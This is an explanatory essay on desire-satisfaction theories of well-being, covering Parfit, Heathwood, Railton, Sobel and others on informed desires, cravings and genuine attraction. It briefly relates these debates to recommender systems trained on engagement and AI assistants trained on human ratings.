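# Desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, and how they judge the effects of AI on the people who use it

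## What is the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, and why do people hold it?

The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Philosophers also call it the desire-fulfilment theory or preferentism, and many welfare economists adopted it in the twentieth century. The theory also bears on AI, because software that picks videos for people or answers their questions learns largely from signs of what they want. Whether this benefits them depends partly on whether getting what they want is good for them.

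Well-being here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It is broader than health and separate from how moral or admirable the life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but it is still an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person in itself. It would not include money, which is good for most people only because of what it buys.

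The theory has two main rivals. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Derek Parfit introduced this three-way division, and most later writers have kept it.

### What the theory counts

In its simplest form, the theory says that it is good in itself for a person when something they want to be the case is, or becomes, the case. A desire is "satisfied" in this sense when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they feel satisfied. The feeling alone does not satisfy a desire. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines strongly wanting not to be deceived by other people. If they deceive him and he never finds out, his state of mind is the same as if they had been honest, but he has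 not got what he wanted. A theory that counts this desire implies that the deception makes his life worse.

Stronger desires count for more, both when they are satisfied and when they are not. Philosophers agree less about whether it also matters how long a person has held a desire.

Most versions of the theory count only the things a person wants for their own sake. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, illustrates why with the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows anyway. Her desire is satisfied, but this does her no good, which makes sense if the snow mattered to her only as a means.

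Heathwood is less sure of this restriction than most. If a father wants to see A's on his son's report card and the son gets straight A's, that seems good for the father, even though he may have wanted the A's only as a means to something else. A defender of the restriction can reply that the father wants his son to do well for its own sake, and that the grades are evidence that he is doing so. This reply probably works for this father, but it means the theorist must explain many ordinary desires by finding the underlying desire that counts.

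### Scoring a whole life

Desire-satisfaction theories can assess in two ways how well a person's whole life goes. A *summative* theory gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, weighted by the desire's strength, and adds them up. A *global* theory counts only the person's desires about their life as a whole, or about large parts of it.

Suppose a woman can stay in the family business or leave to write music. She would rather have the composer's life, and would go on preferring it whichever way things went. Composing is precarious, though, and many of her everyday wants would go unmet. With invented numbers, the summative ledger might read like this:

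| | Stays in the business | Writes music |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday desires satisfied, strength 2 each | 40 × 2 = +80 | 20 × 2 = +40 |
| Everyday desires frustrated, strength 2 each | 5 × 2 = −10 | 15 × 2 = −30 |
| Desire to lead a composer's life, strength 10 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | +60 | +20 |

The summative theory ranks the business first. The global theory ranks music first because it counts only the row about the composer's life. The summative theory also counts that row, but as one entry among many, and the desire would need a strength above 30, more than fifteen times that of an everyday want, to put music first. Doubling every number in the table would not change the rankings, since the choice of unit is arbitrary, but the method does need some way to compare the strength of one desire with that of another.

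Parfit thinks the global version more plausible. One of his reasons is a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is always just barely worth living. If each extra day of the long life adds even a tiny positive amount, enough days will overtake any finite total, so a summative theory must at some point prefer the long drab life. Parfit does not believe that it would be the better one. (His other main case, an addictive drug with a guaranteed supply, raises questions of its own about cravings.)

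Heathwood points out that the global version doesn't account for people who have no desires about their lives as a whole, or couldn't form them, even though things can still go well or badly for them. It is also unclear why a desire about one's whole life should always override particular desires. This matters for measurement because the Happier Lives Institute, a research non-profit, argues that equating well-being with life satisfaction leads to the same judgments as Parfit's global theory. If so, a survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives measures something closer to a global score than a summative one.

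### What is bad for a person

Desire-satisfaction theorists disagree about what to subtract when they add up a person's well-being. One view is that frustrated desires are bad for a person, meaning desires for things that do not come about. The main alternative is that getting what one is averse to is bad, where aversion is the opposite attitude to desire.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has questioned whether a frustrated desire is bad at all, or only a missed good, like a pleasure one happens not to have. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, argues that it is bad, using the example of a cloudy day. Someone who does not care about the weather is neither better nor worse off for the clouds, but someone who wants sun seems worse off than that. Since the indifferent person is at zero, the disappointed one must be below zero, and merely missing a good could not put anyone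 there.

That answer defends the claim that something bad is happening, but it does not show that the frustrated desire is what is bad, since a person who wants sun is usually also averse to cloud. We can separate the two by considering someone who wants a thing but does not mind going without it. In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley describes Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the talent. If the failure pains him, it is plausibly bad for him. If he still wants the career but is completely at peace with never having it, he has missed a benefit, but Kelley sees no further harm. Kelley's principle is that nothing is bad in itself for a person who has no negative attitude towards it.

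Heathwood also tentatively sides with the aversion view, partly because of very simple minds. An animal might hate a smell without being able to form the thought of its absence. The animal then has no frustrated desire for that absence, yet the smell is surely bad for it. This argument depends on what desire is. If wanting something is only being disposed to pursue it, as economists often assume, then being averse to a smell is the same as wanting it gone, and the two views don't differ. They differ only if wanting something means finding it appealing. Kagan leans towards the frustration view despite his doubts, because a person can both want and be averse to the same thing, and the aversion view would then make that thing both good and bad in itself.

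The choice makes little practical difference for strong desires, because few people want something badly but don't mind going without it. It matters more for mild desires. If the composer doesn't mind her unmet everyday desires, and would mind only the loss of her music, the row of frustrated everyday desires is removed and the totals become +70 and +50. The business still scores higher, but by 20 points instead of 40.

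### The case for the theory

The main argument for the theory is about alienation. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good in itself for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Anything else, he thought, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call this requirement the resonance constraint. Kelley gives the example of Henry, who works through an entomology textbook and learns a great deal about insects, but finds the knowledge completely uninteresting. It doesn't seem to have done him any good. Desiring something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive, so a theory based on desire meets the constraint without any additions.

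The constraint supports only part of the theory. It requires that a good appeal to the person, but the good may also have to be worth having. On some hybrid theories, friendship benefits a person only if he or she wants or enjoys it, and counting blades of grass benefits nobody, however keen they are. Railton's proviso about being rational and aware also allows for desires that a person does not have but would have if better informed. An objective-list theorist can reject the constraint and insist that Henry is better off for knowing about insects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that such a theory might be both élitist and true.

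Heathwood also argues that desire can explain why the rival theories look attractive. Nearly everyone wants friends and knowledge, so these would look like universal goods even if they were good for each person only because he or she wanted them. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that they do nothing for someone who truly has no interest in them as that they benefit him anyway. Desire may also explain the appeal of pleasure, if what makes an experience pleasant is that one wants to be having it. When pleasure and preference conflict, preference often seems the better guide to what is good for someone. Parfit borrows the example of Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria. It would be odd to tell Freud that he had misjudged what was better for him merely because the drugs felt nicer.

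This argument is based on how much the theory can explain, and how persuasive it is depends on one's reaction to the person who wants no friends. Readers who think he is missing something won't be persuaded by the fact that most other people want friends.

### The experience machine

Many people come to the desire theory through a thought experiment aimed at hedonism. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience the user chooses, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank and believes that it is all happening. Refusing to plug in for life would be hard to explain if only experiences mattered. Yet most people sense that a life in the tank would not be the best one for them, so hedonism looks false.

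The desire theory readily explains this. People want to write the novel, and in the tank they never write it, so their desire goes unsatisfied even though they feel satisfied.

Nozick himself rejected this use of his example. In 1989, he denied that the machine's fault is withholding something we desire. He wrote that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that some people say they would happily plug in, and seem to have no independent desire for contact with reality. The desire theory implies that the machine may well be best for them, but Bramble reports that we tend to think they are making a mistake. He suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories.

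It is uncertain how far we can rely on this intuition. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers reports that only 16 per cent of the seventy-nine people he gave Nozick's original case would plug in. When he asked another eighty-two people whether a man called Boris should choose the machine in a revised case, 54.5 per cent said yes. Part of the usual refusal may therefore come from something other than a judgement about well-being. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Felipe De Brigard's proposal that people are biased towards keeping things as they are, and Basil Smith's that they want to keep their existing relationships. Bramble replies that the question is whether plugging in would be best for someone, not whether people would choose it, and that most people who ask themselves this directly still answer no. The figures for Boris make that last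 claim less certain, though "should choose" is not quite the same question as "would be best for him".

These surveys weaken the machine argument for the desire theory more than the theory itself. Desire theorists can no longer appeal to a near-universal intuition, but they can still consistently say that whether Boris should plug in depends on what he wants.

### Do we want things because they are good?

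Nozick's remark that we desire contact with reality because it matters is one instance of a much older objection. Aristotle held that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". For example, people want to write a great novel because they think doing so is worthwhile, and their reason for thinking this isn't that it would satisfy a desire of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the idea that things are good because they satisfy desires is, on reflection, quite implausible.

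The desire theorist can answer part of this. The novelist may well want the book because it would be good literature, but that is aesthetic value, and the theory is about why writing it is good *for her*. She can want the book for its own merits, and writing it can still benefit her because she wanted to write it. Some desires also do not seem to follow from any opinion. An animal that wants the taste in its mouth while tasting it has presumably formed no view of the taste's value.

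The answer does not cover cases where people are thinking about their own interests. Someone wondering whether to take a quieter job may ask which choice would be better for her, and come to want whatever she decides is better. Here her desire does seem to depend on a judgement about her own good, which is awkward for a theory on which the good she was trying to discover depends on what she wants. This is probably the deepest objection to the simple theory, and philosophers have not settled it.

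### How satisfied preference became the economists' measure

The desire-satisfaction theory owes much of its present standing to the difficulty of measuring welfare. Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire, and Henry Sidgwick examined a desire theory closely in *The Methods of Ethics* but did not adopt it. Economists made the widest use of the theory. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he needed something he could measure. He therefore proposed to use money as indirect evidence of welfare, since what people will pay for a thing indicates how strongly they desire it, and that desire indicates the welfare they expect from it.

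Later welfare economists still studied people's choices but stopped treating them as evidence of pleasure. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. From choices an economist can rank a person's preferences and build a utility function, a numerical summary of that ranking. Satisfied preferences, once taken as a sign of welfare, came to be treated as welfare itself. In 1977 John Harsanyi stated the principle of preference autonomy, that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences.

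Economists had a good reason to study preferences, which is that they can be measured, but this doesn't support the claim that well-being consists in satisfying them. Anyone who accepts that claim needs arguments like Railton's. The economists' method also brought in a particular notion of what people want. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices, and people can choose things for many reasons besides wanting them.

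### Clicks and ratings

Two common kinds of AI product rely on the same sort of evidence. One is the *recommender system*, software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. A typical one predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate item, watch it to the end or share it. It combines these predictions into a score and ranks the items by score. It then records what the user does and learns from that record. Companies call this recorded use *engagement*, which includes clicks, viewing time and session length. Engagement is a form of revealed preference, collected from many small choices.

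An *AI assistant* is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice and acts at a user's request. Its developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. They then show people two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and they adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Developers now add other signals, including ratings from AI models and tasks whose results a program can check. A human rating is closer to a *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked, than to a revealed preference. The rater is often someone paid to judge answers to other people's questions.

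## Should we count the desires people have, or those they would have if informed?

A choice or a rating shows, at best, what someone wants given what they believe at the time, and those beliefs may be badly mistaken. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the theory would count this desire even if it were limited to things people want for their own sake. The simple theory therefore seems to imply that eating the pie would be good for him, even though it would make him ill.

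Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would suit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young and has led a sheltered life. He can stay a monk, or become a cook or a gardener at a grange outside the monastery. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. His life might well have gone better outside, but nobody could tell this from his preference.

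The usual response is to replace an *actual-desire theory*, which counts the desires a person has, with an *informed-desire theory*, which counts the desires the person would have if fully and vividly informed. On an informed-desire theory, the pie is not good for Heathwood if he would stop wanting it after learning about the allergy, and the grange is good for the monk if he would want to live there once he knew what it was like.

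### What the informed person knows

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends theories of this kind and traces them partly to Henry Sidgwick. On Sidgwick's account, the more strongly a person would desire something given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like, the better it is for them. He also supposed that the person believes they could get it by trying, presumably so that hopelessness does not dull the desire.

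In 1971, John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. On his account, a person who knows all the relevant facts imagines carrying out each plan and picks the one that would best realise their more fundamental desires. The monk would have to imagine years in the kitchen and years in the garden, and ask which life would best serve what he cares about most. The information helps him choose how to meet aims he already has.

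In 1979, Richard Brandt described the process in psychological terms and called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments. The desires that would survive this, or arise from it, are rational in Brandt's sense. The repetition is needed because someone can know that cherries make him ill and still want cherry pie.

Loeb (1995) objects to the causal approach that Brandt and others take. One difficulty is that information can change a desire without giving the person a reason to change it. A nervous traveller who knows that flying is very safe may lose all wish to fly if she pictures a crash vividly and often enough, but that does not show that the flight would be bad for her.

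The information normally includes only non-evaluative facts. The man with the allergy learns that the cherries will make him sick, and how sick he will feel, but not that the pie is bad for him. If the information included facts about what is good for him, those facts would have to hold independently of his informed desires, so the theory could not explain them.

The requirements for counting a desire as informed tend to multiply. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a person choosing between two films. She needs to know about both and be able to understand what she learns. She can't fully learn from a description how each film would affect her, so she must also, in some sense, have seen them. Finally, she must reason well about how to get what she wants. These requirements are sensible for a choice between films, but for a choice between lives,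 she would need to have experienced every life open to her.

### Good in itself and bad on balance

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that the actual-desire theory needs no correction. His main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted, but the argument applies equally well to the pie. Something is *good in itself* for a person if it is good for them leaving aside its effects, and *good on balance* if their whole life would be better for them with it than without it. The actual-desire theory implies that eating the pie is good in itself, but not that it is good on balance.

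Suppose that the man with the allergy has three relevant desires, with invented strengths. The summative theory, which Heathwood defends here, scores his two options like this:

| | Eats the pie | Leaves the pie |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to eat the pie, strength 8 | +8 | −8 |
| Wants not to feel sick that night, strength 9 | −9 | +9 |
| Wants to go hiking the next day, strength 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | −7 | +7 |

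Eating the pie leaves him 14 points worse off, so on this theory, too, he shouldn't eat it. The theory also gives a sensible answer for milder allergies. If the cherries only made him itch a little, and his desire to avoid the itch had a strength of 3, he would score +5 for eating the pie and −5 for leaving it.

Heathwood tests whether a satisfied desire is good in itself by comparing two stretches of life that both end a few minutes after the choice at the river, before any illness. In one the man still has a parched throat, and in the other he has drunk. Heathwood thinks the man is clearly better off so far if he has drunk. In the pie table, only the desire for the pie would count at that point, and eating it would put the man 16 points ahead.

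The reply also covers people who aren't missing any information. Someone may know that he needs a tooth drilled and still not want to go to the dentist. Staying away satisfies a strong desire, but it leads to toothache and meals he can't eat, which frustrate other desires for much longer. Heathwood adds that if the man were going to die right after the appointment whether or not he went, he would be better off skipping it, which suggests that there was nothing wrong with the desire itself.

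The pie case is therefore weak evidence for an informed-desire theory. A man who learned about his allergy might still long for the taste and merely decide not to eat. If he did, the informed-desire theorist would also have to distinguish what is good in itself from what is good on balance to explain the case. Heathwood's reply does not require guessing which desires would remain once people were informed.

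The monk is a harder case because he has no unmet desire to cook or to garden. An actual-desire theorist has to compare the desires he would have in each life. If he would grow to love the garden, and would have more and stronger desires satisfied there, a summative theory can imply that he should have left. Heathwood makes a similar point about taste. Someone who likes only bland background music may tire of it and have nothing else to want, while his twin keeps wanting Mozart, and wants it more intensely. Acquiring better tastes can therefore be good for a person, though perhaps not for someone who will never be able to afford a concert. A global theory can't imply that the monk should have left if it counts only the preference he has when he chooses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case as an objection to global theories.

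Sidgwick also wanted a perfect forecast because people sometimes strive for a thing and find, once they have it, that they no longer want it. He called such things "Dead Sea apples". Heathwood deals with them by counting a desire only if the person still has it while getting what they wanted. If the desire has gone by then, the person does not benefit, and no forecast is needed to explain why. Heathwood still thinks the simple theory is probably false, but his reason is that people have desires about remote events, which is a separate problem from ignorance.

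### Caviar and the ideal advisor

James Griffin accepted that full information would change much of what he wanted. But he pointed out in 1986 that it would be no favour to give him caviar before he had acquired the taste. If he fully appreciated what caviar is like for people who love it, he might well want some. The informed-desire theory would then imply that caviar is good for him as he is, although he would get nothing from it. Shemmer gives the similar example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to work on a hard mathematical problem. That wish is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

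Peter Railton proposed a version that avoids this, in which the informed person considers the actual person's situation and forms a desire on that person's behalf. On this view, which philosophers call the *ideal-advisor theory*, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to get (or, in Railton's own wording, to want or pursue). An informed Griffin may love caviar and still not want anyone to serve it to his actual self, who can't enjoy it. He might prefer that his actual self have something plainer, or slowly begin training his palate.

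The theory now depends on the advisor's attitude to the person advised. Heathwood points out that the advisor might find the actual person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wish him ill. The problem can arise even without contempt. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this *for his own sake*, so we can't infer anything from his desire about the neighbour's good. Similarly, an advisor might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, and we wouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the actual self.

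The obvious remedy is to require the advisor to be benevolent, but this makes the theory circular. Richard Arneson considered stipulating that the advisor's only aim is to advance the well-being of the person advised. The theory, which was meant to explain well-being, would then claim that what is good for a person is what someone who wants what is good for that person would want them to get. Shemmer finds the same circularity in the suggestion that the advisor should leave out whatever the actual person wouldn't enjoy, since this relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain.

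We may be able to avoid circularity if we can describe caring about someone without mentioning their good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Stephen Darwall's suggestion that what contributes to a person's welfare is what one *ought* to want for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. This avoids defining care in terms of welfare, but it relies on a fact about what people ought to want, which a desire theorist would have to explain.

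Shemmer instead requires that the actual person could, in principle, reasonably accept the informed self's advice. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. He would like his actual self to convert too, but the actual self may have no good reason to do so. The constraint rules out such advice. However, Shemmer concludes that even the most coherent version of Railton's theory doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being.

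### Can one mind compare every life?

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes a common ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all their possible lives. She and Sobel argued in the 1990s that no one could occupy this point of view.

Sobel's 1994 argument starts from the idea that some facts about a life are available only to someone who lives it, so the advisor would have to live every life open to the person. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, sets out two ways to do this. In one, the advisor lives the lives in turn and remembers them, but the memories change what the later lives are like. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as their first. In the other, the advisor forgets each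 life before starting the next. The advisor then judges each life without knowing the others, and the verdicts may conflict.

Rosati argues that a person's character limits which lives they can fully appreciate. Norlin (1995), in a review, contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, where a person can try both flavours without becoming someone else. But most people would already have to be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely from one to the other that no stable personality would remain to prefer either.

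Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also suggests giving the advisor only the information that the person is capable of having. This second reply seems more useful, because the monk could spend a month at the grange and a doctor could tell the man about his allergy. Neither case requires someone who has lived every possible life. Murphy (1999), who defends the actual-desire theory, also allows that a more modest information requirement might avoid the objections of Sobel and Rosati.

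Gwern argues that Sobel's argument assumes an advisor who never errs, and that nobody holds other ways of making moral judgements to that standard. A commenter on the post adds that some lives may not be comparable. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better for that person. This is a reasonable view of sympathy and obtuseness, but it means the theory will sometimes give no answer to someone choosing how to live.

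Limiting the information also weakens the original reason for the theory, because the person could still be wrong about whatever is left out. Sobel has not withdrawn his objection. In 2009 he wrote that an idealization that cannot give a perfect forecast loses its main rationale. But he also said that informed-desire accounts remain the most plausible available, and that he could not yet answer all the objections to them.

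### Does an informed desire belong to the person?

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and they may not care what even a perfect advisor wants for them. Norlin illustrates her point with a woman who hates chocolate. She has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would want her to. Raibley's *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010) raises the related worry that a person's informed counterpart may be too different from them to be a reliable guide to their good.

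Rosati's argument relies on the resonance constraint. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for a requirement of this sort and concludes that none succeeds. But rejecting the constraint would undermine desire theorists' main argument, which depends on it. Sobel instead argues that informed desires satisfy the constraint. A person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would like it, is not alienated from it. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good, and do not feel threatened by the new desires the answers might give them.

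The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection. Suppose someone would want a thing if fully informed, but does not want it now. Giving it to them satisfies none of their desires. According to the entry, anyone who claims that it benefits them anyway has adopted an objective-list theory and is merely using informed desires to find out what belongs on the list.

David Enoch made a similar point in 2005 with the example of a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct, and there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if desires *make* things good for people, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires before counting them.

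Sobel replies that the informed person has a fact to get right, which is what the desired thing is really like. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Correcting her picture makes her desire fit the real marriage, and this doesn't require any independent standard of what is good for her.

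This explains well why her desire should carry less weight. It is less helpful with the pie, because the man may know exactly how the pie will taste. His mistake is about what will happen afterwards, which Heathwood can account for by adding up the consequences. Sobel replies that pineapple could be good for a person who has no wish to try it but would love the taste. This does not show that a desire can benefit someone who never has it, because an actual-desire theorist can agree with Sobel as long as the person would actually want to go on tasting the pineapple while eating it. Griffin would have no such desire when he ate the caviar.

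*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it, and that how they would have felt about it had they never led it is irrelevant. No single mind then has to compare every life, because each life is judged by the attitudes the person would have in it. This view requires giving up the idea that a person's preference between two lives settles which is better for them.

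Several philosophers, including Eden Lin (2019), have therefore argued that subjectivists, who think that a person's good depends on that person's own attitudes, need not idealize. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, extends the argument to people whose wants have adapted to oppression, a case that many take to show the need for idealized desires. Donald Hubin offers a compromise, counting only actual desires for things for their own sake. If someone is disappointed on getting what they wanted, he takes this as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. The woman who marries her sweetheart, for example, may have wanted companionship all along. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require idealization, but not in the form that most subjectivists have in mind.

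Someone who counts actual desires must accept that satisfying a desire based on ignorance is always somewhat good for the person, even when the consequences are terrible. They must also give up much of what makes idealization appealing. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay sympathetic to that appeal, says that a key aim of idealization is to explain how people can be mistaken about what to value. On an actual-desire theory, people can be wrong about what will satisfy them or what they will have to give up for it, but they can't be wrong to want a thing for its own sake if they would go on wanting it. The theory can still count only some actual desires, such as those for things the person finds appealing.

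Theorists who count informed desires must say how much information is enough, without choosing the amount that gives the answers they like. AI developers who appeal to what users would endorse on reflection face the same question. The theorists must also either require that the person actually come to want the thing, which makes their view much closer to the actual-desire theory, or accept that things can benefit people who will never want them. Information may also fail to remove the desires that seem most in need of correction, since a fully informed mathematician might still want above all to count blades of grass.

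## Does satisfying a craving make a person better off?

A smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes do may still crave one, so full information does not remove every desire that seems to do people no good. Parfit isolates this problem by imagining that he tells someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if they do not satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives them ample supplies, so they never have to wait that long. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of each day goes on as before.

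Most people would refuse the offer, and an addict of this kind would probably always regret the addiction. But the regret might be mild, since the only cost is having to carry supplies around. With invented strengths, an ordinary day would score like this:

| | Addicted | Not addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the morning's injection, strength 10 | +10 | no such desire |
| Wants not to be an addict, strength 3 | −3 | +3 |
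| Wants not to have to carry supplies, strength 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total for the day | +6 | +4 |

The addict has a net gain of 2 points a day, or 730 a year. Counting the wish not to be an addict only once, instead of every day, would make the gain larger. Parfit finds it implausible that the addict is any better off. If he were, anyone could improve other people's lives by giving them strong new desires that are easy to satisfy.

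The reply to the cherry pie case does not work for Parfit's drug. Eating the pie was bad on balance because it made the man ill, but the drug has no such effects. Desire theorists therefore have to change which desires they count, or what they count as a gain.

### Wanting to be rid of a desire

In 1994, the philosopher Richard Kraut wrote that desire theorists can easily handle addictions by giving special weight to *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. On a strict version of this proposal, a desire counts only if the person wants to have it. The addict wishes he did not have his craving, so the +10 is removed from the table and he is worse off than before.

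Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. Some people live in the moment and never form any attitude towards their own desires, and many animals cannot. On the strict version, nothing they get is good for them. A dog that wants its dinner doesn't also want to want it, but the dinner is surely good for the dog.

A more lenient version excludes only the desires that a person wants *not* to have. The dog's desire for dinner then counts, because the dog has no objection to it. Parfit himself objects to this version. Someone in great pain intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since the state would not be painful if they did not dislike it. The lenient version therefore excludes the desire, and implies that great pain can't be bad for anyone.

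A defender might reply that the patient objects to the pain, not to the desire, while the addict objects to the craving itself. But the patient would gladly take a pill that stopped them minding the sensation, just as the addict would take one that stopped the craving. If willingness to take such a pill shows that a desire is unwanted, then the patient's desire is unwanted too.

### Letting the whole life decide

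Parfit's own solution is the global theory, which counts only preferences about one's life as a whole. The addict would prefer not to become addicted and would later prefer to be cured. The theory ignores the addict's desire for the drug each morning because, Parfit says, the addict has already considered those desires in forming these preferences.

The theory has the same trouble with dogs and unreflective people, who have no such view. One could ask which whole life an unreflective person *would* want if they thought about it, but this helps little with a dog. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also doubt that global desires should always prevail. A man may have decided long ago that serious people don't garden, and then spend a delightful afternoon planting beans. His general view of life isn't obviously the better guide to whether the afternoon was good for him.

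*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) adds a case of self-sacrifice, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto himself. On reflection, he prefers this outcome, but it is clearly not the best one for him. A summative theory can explain why, because dying deprives him of everything he would have gone on to want and get. A theory based on his overall preference seems to imply that his death was in his interest. Heathwood concludes that desire theorists face a dilemma, since summative theories have trouble with Parfit's addict and theories based on overall preferences have trouble with the trolley case.

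### Behavioural desire and genuine attraction

Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "want". He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, so the man reluctantly visits him instead. Since nobody forced him, he must in one sense have wanted to go, but in another sense he did not want to go at all.

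Heathwood calls the first sense *behavioural desire*. To want something in this sense is to be disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. A person then by definition most wants whatever they freely choose, and one desire is stronger than another if they would choose to satisfy it instead. The second sense is *genuine attraction*, which means finding something appealing and being at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. People can freely do things that don't attract them at all. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being.

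He supports the distinction with several cases that cause trouble for a theory of behavioural desire:

- A smoker gives up and spends a month fighting intense cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. He would still say that it was a terrible month. If he happened to die of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of it, he would have been better off smoking.
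- Someone dying for the last slice of pizza insists that a friend have it. He got the outcome he chose and never regrets it, but he seems to have acted against his own interest.
- Lois, a visitor to a museum, overhears a remark about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and thinks that she wouldn't want that either. Judged by what she would choose or pay, this is one of her strongest desires of the day. Forming it and having it satisfied does her no good.

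In each case, the behavioural desire is satisfied but the person finds little or nothing appealing in the result. On Heathwood's theory, giving up the pizza may still be good for the person if his friend's pleasure in it delights him. A theory that simply excluded moral or unselfish desires would rule this out. Railton's point about alienation also supports requiring genuine attraction, since people can be disposed to pursue things that don't appeal to them.

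Parfit does not say whether the injection appeals to his addict. Heathwood suspects that it doesn't, and compares the addict to Warren Quinn's imagined man, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. On this reading, the injections don't benefit the addict, just as turning on radios doesn't benefit Quinn's man.

If the injection does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the drug makes him better off, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. He argues that the word "addict" biases us. Real addictions damage health, work and relationships, but this one doesn't, so giving him the drug is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love. This is fairly persuasive if we imagine the addict looking forward to his mornings, but less so if he also hates that he looks forward to them. Heathwood can count that too, since finding one's own craving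 repellent is an attitude that involves some feeling. He describes a recovering heroin user who is drawn to the ritual of injecting, gives in, gets no high, and is dismayed at having given in. He judges the episode mixed and probably bad overall.

Heathwood considers the objection that his theory, too, excludes too much, because it implies that winning isn't good for a being that plays chess to win but is never pleased by winning or bothered by losing. He suspects that people who think winning is good for such a being are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. A being that truly didn't care would be like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue when it won, and he thinks that nothing would be good for such a being.

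Severe depression is probably a harder case. A student who finds nothing appealing may still force herself through her final exams because she means to become a nurse. Heathwood's theory implies that passing does her no good in itself at the time. He could appeal to what she will want when she recovers, or to any dread she has of failing. But if she has no such dread and never recovers, he has to say she gained nothing by passing, which is difficult to accept about someone who worked so hard for it.

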